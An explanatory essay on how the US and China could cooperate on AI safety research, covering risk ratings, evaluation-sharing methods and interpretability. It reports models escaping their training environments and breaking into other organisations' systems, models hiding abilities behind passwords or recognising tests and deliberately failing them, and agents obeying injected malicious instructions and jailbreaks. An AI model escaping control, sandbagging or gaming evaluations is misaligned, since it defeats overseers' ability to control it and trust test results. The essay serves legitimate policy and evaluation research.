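Parallel runs can include private models. The American team tests an American model, the Chinese team tests a Chinese one, and they exchange only the test procedure and the results. No chips or weights cross the border, and neither team needs access to the other's model. If the Chinese model fails more often, though, the cause could be the model or a difference in how the teams ran the test. A company could also allow its team to report only the good results.

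The teams can address the first problem by testing the same open-weight model first. If each gives it the same 1,000 problems and it fails about 30% of them, chance alone would rarely separate the teams' scores by more than four percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that they were running the test differently. Once they have fixed any such difference, each can test its own country's private model. A gap of ten points would then probably reflect a real difference between the models, provided both teams reported all their results.

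## Which kinds of safety research would help a rival most

Training methods that make a model behave better would probably help a rival most, because they often make the model more useful too. Shared computers and tests for dangerous abilities come next, and agreed definitions and procedures would help a rival least. Researchers could do much of this work together without a licence if they published it, so a government can't rely on export law to block everything it would rather not share.

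Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of safety research by how much a country would risk by working on them with a rival. They did not rate training methods. The case for ranking training methods as the riskiest area rests on one of their examples and on what other researchers have since written about AI agents.

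### Four ways joint research can backfire

Joint work can make the world's best models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The method improves both safety and performance.

A country in the lead will worry more about helping its rival catch up. If a method improves American and Chinese models equally, the gap stays the same, and a government that cares only about its lead loses nothing. Someone who fears powerful AI itself might object to the same research even if one country did it alone.

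Some projects would also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak, and few governments would tell a rival that. Finally, a partner could use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

### How the four areas compare

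| Area | Raises the abilities of the best models | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

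Bucknall and colleagues rated no risk higher than moderate. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification, but need not avoid the other two areas.

Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident or when a model is too dangerous to release. They scored best because the partners only write down what both already know. The main danger is political. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of their own. Chinese companies have pushed some standards through a UN agency, and China could then apply those standards to foreign firms. Bucknall and colleagues consider such abuse the exception.

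Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Confirming a claim does not improve the model, and the partners can agree beforehand what they will check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory only with cameras of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security. A partner could also build a flaw into the verification tools that would let it cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They favour joint work on verification because each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped to build.

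Evaluations are riskier because a tester has to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques for this are useful to its developer. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it. And testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon draws on knowledge that governments keep secret.

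Infrastructure scored worst because it has many uses. Researchers could use a shared computing cluster to study safety or to build a more powerful model, though each partner could watch how the other used it. Some infrastructure is much safer to share. Inspect, a software package from Britain's AI Safety Institute for running tests, reveals almost nothing about any country's secrets.

### What the ratings rest on

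Bucknall and colleagues set the ratings using their own judgement, based on published research and historical cases, and call the result a "preliminary assessment". They did not run an experiment, measure how much any past project had helped a rival, or define the boundary between "minimal" and "moderate". All of them worked at Western institutions, so the ratings may miss things that Beijing considers sensitive. They left the benefits of cooperation for later work, so the ratings alone aren't enough to judge whether a project is worth its risks.

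Bucknall and colleagues also judged some areas more strictly than others. Verification and protocols got low risk scores partly because partners could avoid the sensitive topics. Evaluations got a "moderate" for exposing secrets because some tests involve weapons and hacking, although partners could avoid those too. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a joint test of whether a model produces false or biased content would reveal no such secrets. A project's exact topic therefore probably matters more than its area. An evaluation on a harmless topic may be safer to share than a verification project that requires detailed knowledge of chips.

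The most important omission from the four areas is training methods. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the paper's clearest example of safety work that improves performance. The four areas also leave out interpretability.

### The case against cooperation

The public argument over working with China began in earnest after the May summit. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would discuss keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals, Semafor reported. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were open to talks, but Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft was likely. In September, Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

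Few opponents have set out their whole argument in one place, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Methods that make models safer also make them more useful.
2. Talks and joint projects reveal each side's weaknesses.
3. China will take what it is offered and give little back.
4. Whatever helps China's AI harms the United States.

#### Safety methods make models more useful

Research that makes AI safer often makes it more commercially useful too, and some supporters of cooperation say so themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) says that worries about reliability and security are among the main things holding back the use of AI agents, so progress "is as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". For example, an agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page is safer, and a bank is more likely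 to buy it. The paper also says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often has "little to no competitive cost". That is plausible for a shared definition of an incident, but much less so for a method that makes agents reliable enough to sell.

Even under this premise, some useful methods could still be shared, because the partner might soon work them out for itself. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, are three to twelve months behind the leading models. Withholding a method from developers that close behind may not delay them for long.

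#### Cooperation reveals weaknesses

Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued for talks in July because they showed Americans where Chinese AI was going and what had failed. She asked why the United States would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to keep engineers away from the talks.

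Both sides can limit what they reveal by studying a problem that everyone can already see, such as the flaws of an open-weight model. But the most valuable topics tend to be more sensitive. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for official talks by how feasible progress was and how much it would matter. The topics with the highest combined ratings were AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Bucknall and colleagues thought joint evaluations were most likely to leak secrets when the subject was weapons.

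The experts disagreed about which topics were realistic. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China. They gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues, and were more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel found the experts through professional contacts and referrals, so the poll is a useful record of informed opinion but cannot show what most experts think.

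The threat from non-state actors may be the best compromise topic. The two governments could discuss what a terrorist group might do with a model that anyone can download, without describing their own models or weapons. But they would have to keep the discussion general, because a detailed account of how an attack would work is itself dangerous.

#### China may take without giving

Opponents of joint research can cite several earlier failures of cooperation between the two countries. When Xi visited Washington in 2015, they agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on each side's intent and neither trusted the other to judge it. In 2022, China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. During the 2023 dispute over a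 Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to use a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Americans hold things back too. Semafor, citing the New York Times, reported that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. The company had obvious security reasons, but Chinese researchers could fairly say they were also being asked to cooperate without seeing what mattered.

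The usual proposal is to start with exchanges in which neither side loses much if the other cheats. Kimmel suggests a working group that begins by sharing basic information and does more as trust grows. This suits protocols and published research, where there is nothing to steal. It doesn't help when one side has to hand over something valuable first, such as a set of hidden test problems. It also doesn't address Kimmel's concern that either government may want talks mainly to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

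#### What helps China's AI harms the United States

The argument against sharing safety research with China shows only that China would gain, unless one also assumes that its gain would harm the United States. The reply is that an unsafe model built in either country can hurt people in the other, so each country has a stake in the other's safety.

Events in 2026 made that reply much stronger. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July a group of OpenAI models escaped from their training environment, then broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its models had broken into three other organisations that month. Gemini, from Google, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also went beyond what their testers had intended. The fund cites a case in which OpenAI agents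 hijacked a German website, so the harm has already crossed a border. Labs in both countries have now lost control of a model during testing, so neither country can assume that only the other's labs are careless.

The reply gives each country a reason to want safer models in the other, but a country could often achieve that by publishing its methods. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. This didn't require a joint project. The United States later refused to help China with the same locks. Joint research has to offer more than publication does. It can produce tests that work in both languages and tools that both sides trust, and a Chinese company may find it easier to adopt a method that Chinese scientists helped develop.

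The opponents have a strong case against joint work on training methods for agents, or on tests that involve weapons secrets. Shared definitions and published methods for checking claims give the partner little that it could use against anyone, so the case against working on those together is weak.

### China's worry about containment

Chinese critics object instead that Washington uses safety as an excuse to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

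A September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to confirm this. He called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on the chips China can buy. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei's two positions are consistent if the aim is to slow the most dangerous work everywhere while keeping an American lead, but a Chinese reader can reasonably ask why China should help achieve that.

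Other Chinese figures were more positive. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that in July Xi called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Kimmel warns, however, that "secure and controllable" AI can mean technology that is safe from foreign threats as well as safe for its users. Partners could therefore agree on such a phrase without agreeing on a research question.

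The 2024 talks in Geneva failed partly because the two sides had different goals. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie advises Washington to reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends also keeping open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. It recommends that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts.

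This would protect research from the trade dispute but also remove what China most wanted in 2024, so Beijing would have to want the safety work for its own sake. Xi's words suggest it may, though it would be better evidence if Beijing sent engineers to the next round.

### What scientists from both countries have agreed

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties declare shared aims and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Most of what prominent American and Chinese scientists have jointly produced on AI safety is coordination.

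The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that end in signed statements. Four scientists started it in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Canadian Yoshua Bengio. The signatories speak for themselves, not their governments.

The Beijing statement of 2024 set "red lines" that included a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power or deceive its creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice later that year, called for research on independent ways to verify safety claims. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai backed red lines again and asked for research on systems that are safe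 by design.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories of its statement warned that people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that they wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on leading models and improve evaluations. Bessent named much the same subject a month later.

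The Singapore Consensus covers research priorities in more detail. Singapore's government brought scientists together in April 2025 and May 2026, and each meeting led to a report. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second, including staff of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Huawei took part even though it is on the Entity List. A research institute under China's industry ministry also contributed, but the list of contributors does not appear to include any US government agency.

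The contributors commented on several rounds of drafts, which is a weaker commitment than signing. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as "points of broad consensus", so a contributor may well disagree with particular items. The 2025 report had three themes: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems in use. The 2026 report adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, safeguards that people cannot easily remove from open-weight models, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

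Bengio and colleagues also name "areas of mutual interest" where developers risk little by working together, including some verification mechanisms, risk management standards, and risk evaluations. They cite Bucknall and colleagues in support, although that paper found evaluations harder to share than the other two.

These documents are not independent evidence for one another, because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio is a co-author of the Bucknall paper, a founder of IDAIS and a member of the Singapore steering committee. Sören Mindermann helped to write both the Bucknall paper and the Singapore report, and Saad Siddiqui, joint first author of the Bucknall paper, worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. The documents' agreement shows that a group of well-connected scientists has settled on similar priorities, but it is weak evidence of what scientists who avoid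 such meetings think.

### What they have done together

Joint writing has progressed the most. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio (2026) chaired, and 29 countries nominated advisers. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), the United States commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that unofficial US–China talks also led to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors. The Singapore report's companion on managing the risks of AI agents draws on leading developers' accounts of their own practices and is close to the protocol work that Bucknall and colleagues favour.

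Official bodies have so far run joint experiments only with allies. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, and a wider network of such institutes ran a joint pilot test. The United States hosted that network in San Francisco without inviting China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. American and Chinese government bodies do not appear to have announced a similar test.

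American and Chinese academics have worked together on AI safety for years. China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and still was in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. Most American papers on the subject, however, had no foreign co-author.

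## Sharing methods for testing models

American and Chinese testers could share most parts of an evaluation without showing each other a private model. They can put the software, the scoring rules and the statistics online. The tasks are much harder to share, especially those about biological or cyber attacks. Each side will probably not share the detailed results for its best models.

### The parts of an evaluation

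Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI agent could break into a hospital's computers. The team first describes the threat, which is who might misuse the model and how. For example, a criminal with little training might use it to steal patient records. The team then writes tasks, such as getting a password out of a simulated server. Software connects the model to the server and records the model's actions. Scoring rules define success, and statistical methods turn the scores into a result with a margin of error.

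| Part | What to publish | What to exchange privately | What to keep at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A general description | Which threats each side takes most seriously | Intelligence about real attackers |
| Tasks | Practice tasks and the method for writing more | Hidden tasks on harmless subjects | Tasks that contain dangerous knowledge |
| Software | Nearly all of it | Fixes for security flaws, until users have installed them | Links to a company's own systems |
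| Scoring rules | The rules | Disputed examples | Answer keys to dangerous tasks |
| Statistics | All of it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Results | Scores for open-weight models | Whether a private model is under an agreed limit | Full records of what a private model did |

The partners should first agree on what kind of attacker they are testing for, because the meaning of a score depends on it. A model that clearly explains a standard hacking tool would help a beginner a lot but an expert hardly at all. Two teams with different attackers in mind could both be right to give the same model very different ratings.

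Scoring rules can greatly change a test's result. Many models refuse to help with an attack. If testers count each refusal as a failure, the score reflects the model's willingness to help as well as its ability, and it understates how dangerous the model would be if someone got around the safeguards. A test of ability should therefore use a version without safeguards where one exists. A separate test can measure how well the safeguards hold.

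The rules also have to specify how hard testers try to get a model to perform well, including how many attempts it gets, how long it can work and which tools it can use. Teams can agree on these limits without revealing their best techniques for improving a model's performance.

### Why biological and cyber tasks are the hardest to share

The answer key for a biological test can be more dangerous than the questions. To grade a model's reply about how to grow a dangerous virus, a tester needs correct instructions to compare it with. Sending those instructions to a foreign laboratory would spread the knowledge that the test is meant to help contain.

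Researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to get around this in 2024 with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and the researchers removed sensitive material before publishing them. A Chinese team can download and use the questions. But a high score shows only that a model knows the surrounding science, not that it could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, which is closer to what governments fear.

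If a cyber task asks the model to exploit an unknown flaw in real software, anyone who receives the task learns where the flaw is and could use it in an attack. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid people to share information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A Chinese university therefore could not send such a task to an American testing body, even if both governments endorsed cooperation. American controls and China's draft list could add obstacles.

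Testers can use invented systems instead. Cybench, an American benchmark, takes 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which players look for flaws that the organisers planted. Researchers can share these tasks freely because doing so endangers nobody's computers. Real company networks are larger and messier, so the scores are a rough guide to the damage a model could do there.

### Why exposed tasks lose value

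Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a published task may end up in the training data along with its answer. The model can then reproduce the answer instead of working it out. In 2024 researchers at the American company Scale AI wrote about a thousand school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models' scores differed little between the two sets.

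The effect of exposing test questions depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous ability looks more dangerous than it is. Exposure can make a model look safer when the test measures whether it refuses harmful requests, because the developer can train it to refuse the requests in the test without teaching it to refuse similar ones. A developer who wanted a low score on dangerous ability could also train the model to fail the exposed tasks, and rivals have more reason than allies to worry about this.

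Test developers usually hide some of the tasks so that models can't be trained on them, but rival countries would have to agree on who holds the hidden tasks. It may be better to publish the method for writing tasks and let each country write its own set. The two sets won't be equally hard, but the teams can measure the difference by running both on the same open-weight model. They would have to write new tasks regularly, which costs money but needs no licence.

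### What the safety institutes have tested together

The best template for a joint exercise is the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States launched this group of government testing bodies in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China did not take part in any of the network's first three joint exercises.

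| Exercise | Models | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Agents that might leak data, help with fraud or carry out cyber attacks |

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, a pilot. All three models in the first two exercises were open-weight, so nobody had to ask a company for access.

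Singapore led the second exercise, with participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and sorted them into five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English, though the gap varied by language and kind of harm.

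The testers also had another model mark the answers, and people checked its marks. How often the people and the model disagreed depended on the language. In a US–China exercise, if an American team marks English answers with one model and a Chinese team marks Mandarin answers with another, a difference in scores may come from the marking models. The teams would need bilingual people to mark a shared sample.

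The network has thus tested models in Mandarin without China. Chinese institutions could have supplied native speakers and local knowledge, such as how fraud works on Chinese payment apps.

In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and cared less about the scores, because small choices about tools or settings can change what an agent manages to do. American and Chinese officials could do the same by comparing testing methods on a public model, which would not produce a ranking that could embarrass either government.

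China has had a counterpart to these institutes since February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several universities and research institutes. The network could invite this association, but it is less clear which member would extend the invitation, because the United States, which launched the network, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

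### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has tested Chinese models without asking China. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on its own computers. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

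CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

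Critics, many of them developers who use open models, thought the evaluation was partly a sales pitch. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave them some reason to think so by presenting it as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The critics also pointed out that CAISI had not found a backdoor or any sign that the downloaded models sent data to China.

The comparison also partly measures how each company chose to release its model, because a private model may have filters around it that downloaded weights lack. A test of Communist Party narratives does measure something real, but a Chinese institute would not agree to it without a matching test of American models on American official narratives.

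None of this fully explains the gap between 94% and 8%, which probably reflects a real weakness in DeepSeek's safety training at the time. However, a Chinese engineer can't repeat the tests that CAISI kept private, and has little reason to trust a rival's commerce ministry. The same test would have been more persuasive in China if a Chinese team had agreed on the jailbreak and the scoring beforehand and then run it on the same files. Either country can already test the other's open-weight models alone, so the best argument for a joint exercise is that its results would be more persuasive.

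### What Chinese testers have published

Publications by Chinese institutions show that the two sides already test for many of the same things. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It sets yellow lines as early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards, and red lines past which a model should no longer be developed or used.

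The laboratory then tested leading models, including American ones, in seven areas: cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, self-copying, AI research without human control, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some models that reason before they answer crossed it for deception or self-copying. None crossed it for cyber attack. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

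These results describe the models of mid-2025, and the reassuring result about cyber attacks is no longer reliable after the break-ins of July 2026. The method is now more useful than the scores. It describes each threat by where the model operates, who might cause the harm and what the model must be able to do. An American tester could use these descriptions immediately.

In September 2025 a Chinese standards body issued version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, a government-backed document that covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control. Concordia AI has begun to track models from American, Chinese and European developers on the same benchmarks, many of them public. The two countries therefore already have a common vocabulary for testing models, but they still have to decide which scores are too high.

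### The exchange that Bessent described

The American offer grew over the year. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the talks on non-state actors Bessent announced in May were to produce a protocol for best practices. In September, Bessent expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models, according to a statement to Axios relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The speech of 10 November mentioned testing.

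The Treasury released the prepared text that day, Newsroom America reported. The sentence on testing begins "We also expect" and extends the exchange to practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was making a forecast and did not say that China had agreed. The two countries could share "best practices" for testing without sharing tasks, scores or access to a model. But he was talking about tests before release, when companies are most secretive, so even discussing real cases would be delicate.

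Chinese accounts of the speech differ on this point. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, wrote for Xinhua that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but did not mention the exchange on testing. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that Bessent hoped to exchange norms for testing large models. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in science and technology at the same dinner, but Phoenix TV did not report any reply from him on testing.

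Xinhua may have had little space, but the September agreement did not mention testing in either language. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed the plan since, so for now it is an American proposal. A China Daily editorial of 12 November welcomed dialogue on AI but complained that Washington was promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. Beijing could easily use the same complaint to ask for something in return.

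Two weeks after the speech, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described testing before release as a subject for the future in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin. Abiri argues that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Abiri thought an idea that had become American policy stood in the way. The Straits Times reported that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Officials could exchange practices without new rules, but companies would be free to ignore whatever the officials learned.

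Some Chinese commentators want more than an exchange of practices. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, Zhang (2026) considers safety tests and technical standards among the more feasible areas for cooperation, largely because a company that has to pass completely different tests in each country pays twice. Zhang suggests that the two countries make some methods compatible through international standards bodies, then recognise some of each other's standards, for example on privacy, safety testing and labels for AI-generated content.

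Recognition would require much more trust than compatible methods do, because a regulator would have to accept a result it had not produced. It would also be of little use for the most dangerous abilities. Zhang supports shared testing but would keep strict limits on military AI and on the ability to attack critical infrastructure, which would probably exclude the most sensitive cyber tasks.

China Economic Net (2026), a state news site, published a vaguer hope that the dialogue would improve systems for assessing safety risks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said both countries face risks from AI-assisted cyber attacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents. More practically, Sun proposed that the two governments name the departments responsible and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US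 cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The US Treasury doesn't test models, so Bessent would have to bring people from CAISI or the companies.

### A worked example with 400 tasks

Suppose the two governments worry about agents that can break into ordinary office networks. They agree on 400 tasks set in invented networks, a limit of 6%, and a rule that each side will disclose only whether its model is below that limit. Each side then tests its own best model on its own computers.

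The American model succeeds at 12 of the 400 tasks, or 3%. With a different 400 tasks of the same kind it might have managed 8 or 17, so the testers calculate a 95% interval. A common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the success rate (0.03), n is the number of tasks (400), and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If testers repeated the test with many sets of tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind.

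The governments have agreed that the whole interval must lie under the limit. Since 5.2% is less than 6%, the Americans report "below the limit". The Chinese side can work out that the model succeeded at 14 tasks or fewer, because 15 successes would have raised the top of the interval to 6.1%. It does not learn the exact number, which tasks the model solved or how it solved them.

The two governments need to set the limit before anyone runs the test. With a limit of 5%, a model with 12 successes would fail and one with 11 would pass. A government that knew its model's score would be tempted to argue for whichever limit suited it.

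The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 400 tasks are really 20 groups of 20 similar ones, a model that solves one task in a group is more likely to solve the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, and the 400 tasks provide only as much information as about 83 independent ones. The interval widens to between 0.9% and 9.2%, and the Americans can no longer report that the model is below the limit.

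If the tasks are varied enough, the report is good evidence that the model rarely succeeds at such tasks when tested this way. It provides no evidence about other kinds of attack. Its value also depends on whether the Americans ran the test honestly, which the Chinese side would have to check by other means.

Even an honest test can understate a model's abilities if the testers don't try hard enough. Suppose the 3% comes from one attempt at each task. If every attempt at every task had an independent 3% chance of success, a hacker who let the model try each task ten times would succeed at about 26% of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰). In practice some tasks are easy and others impossible, so repeated attempts would help less. But the success rate with repeated attempts could still be far above 6%, and the interval doesn't account for this because it covers only chance differences between tasks.

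Each side also has a reason to test its own model less thoroughly, since a low score lets it release the model without an argument. The agreement should therefore set minimums for attempts, working time and tools. It could also require each team to train a copy of its model on practice tasks before the test. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password.

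A model that detects the test is a harder problem. Suppose a model could solve 10% of the tasks if it tried, but it recognises 70% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It tries the other 120 and solves 12. The testers get the same 3% and interval, although the model's real ability is well over the limit.

Models have been able to recognise many tests for some time. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and people scored 0.92. A model must be able to recognise tests before it can deliberately fail only those, though recognising a test does not mean it will fail on purpose.

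Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method is reliable, because a model may not write down what it has noticed. The agreement should therefore allow a third answer, "inconclusive", if the testers find such signs in more than an agreed share of the tasks. A government that gave this answer would have to improve its test and run it again on new tasks.

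## Joint research on how models work inside

American and Chinese researchers can study the inner workings of open-weight models together on ordinary university equipment, and they already build on each other's published tools. They can't check whether a finding also holds for a closed model, because only the company that owns the model has its weights.

Interpretability could help evaluators detect when a model has recognised a test without writing that it has. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool trained to describe the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in plain English. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that the model had recognised a test. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected one.

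### What an experiment needs

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers adjusts one after another. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers need the model's weights to record this activity, because a service that only returns answers doesn't reveal it.

Researchers also need enough computing power to run the model on a lot of text and to train tools for interpreting recordings of its internal activity. They then have to test their explanation by changing that activity and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Otherwise they may mistake something that only responds to the word "sorry" for what makes the model refuse a request.

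### Splitting activity into features

A single number in the activity rarely means anything by itself, because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers for and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as Chinese text. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe the activity with as few features as possible:

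f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

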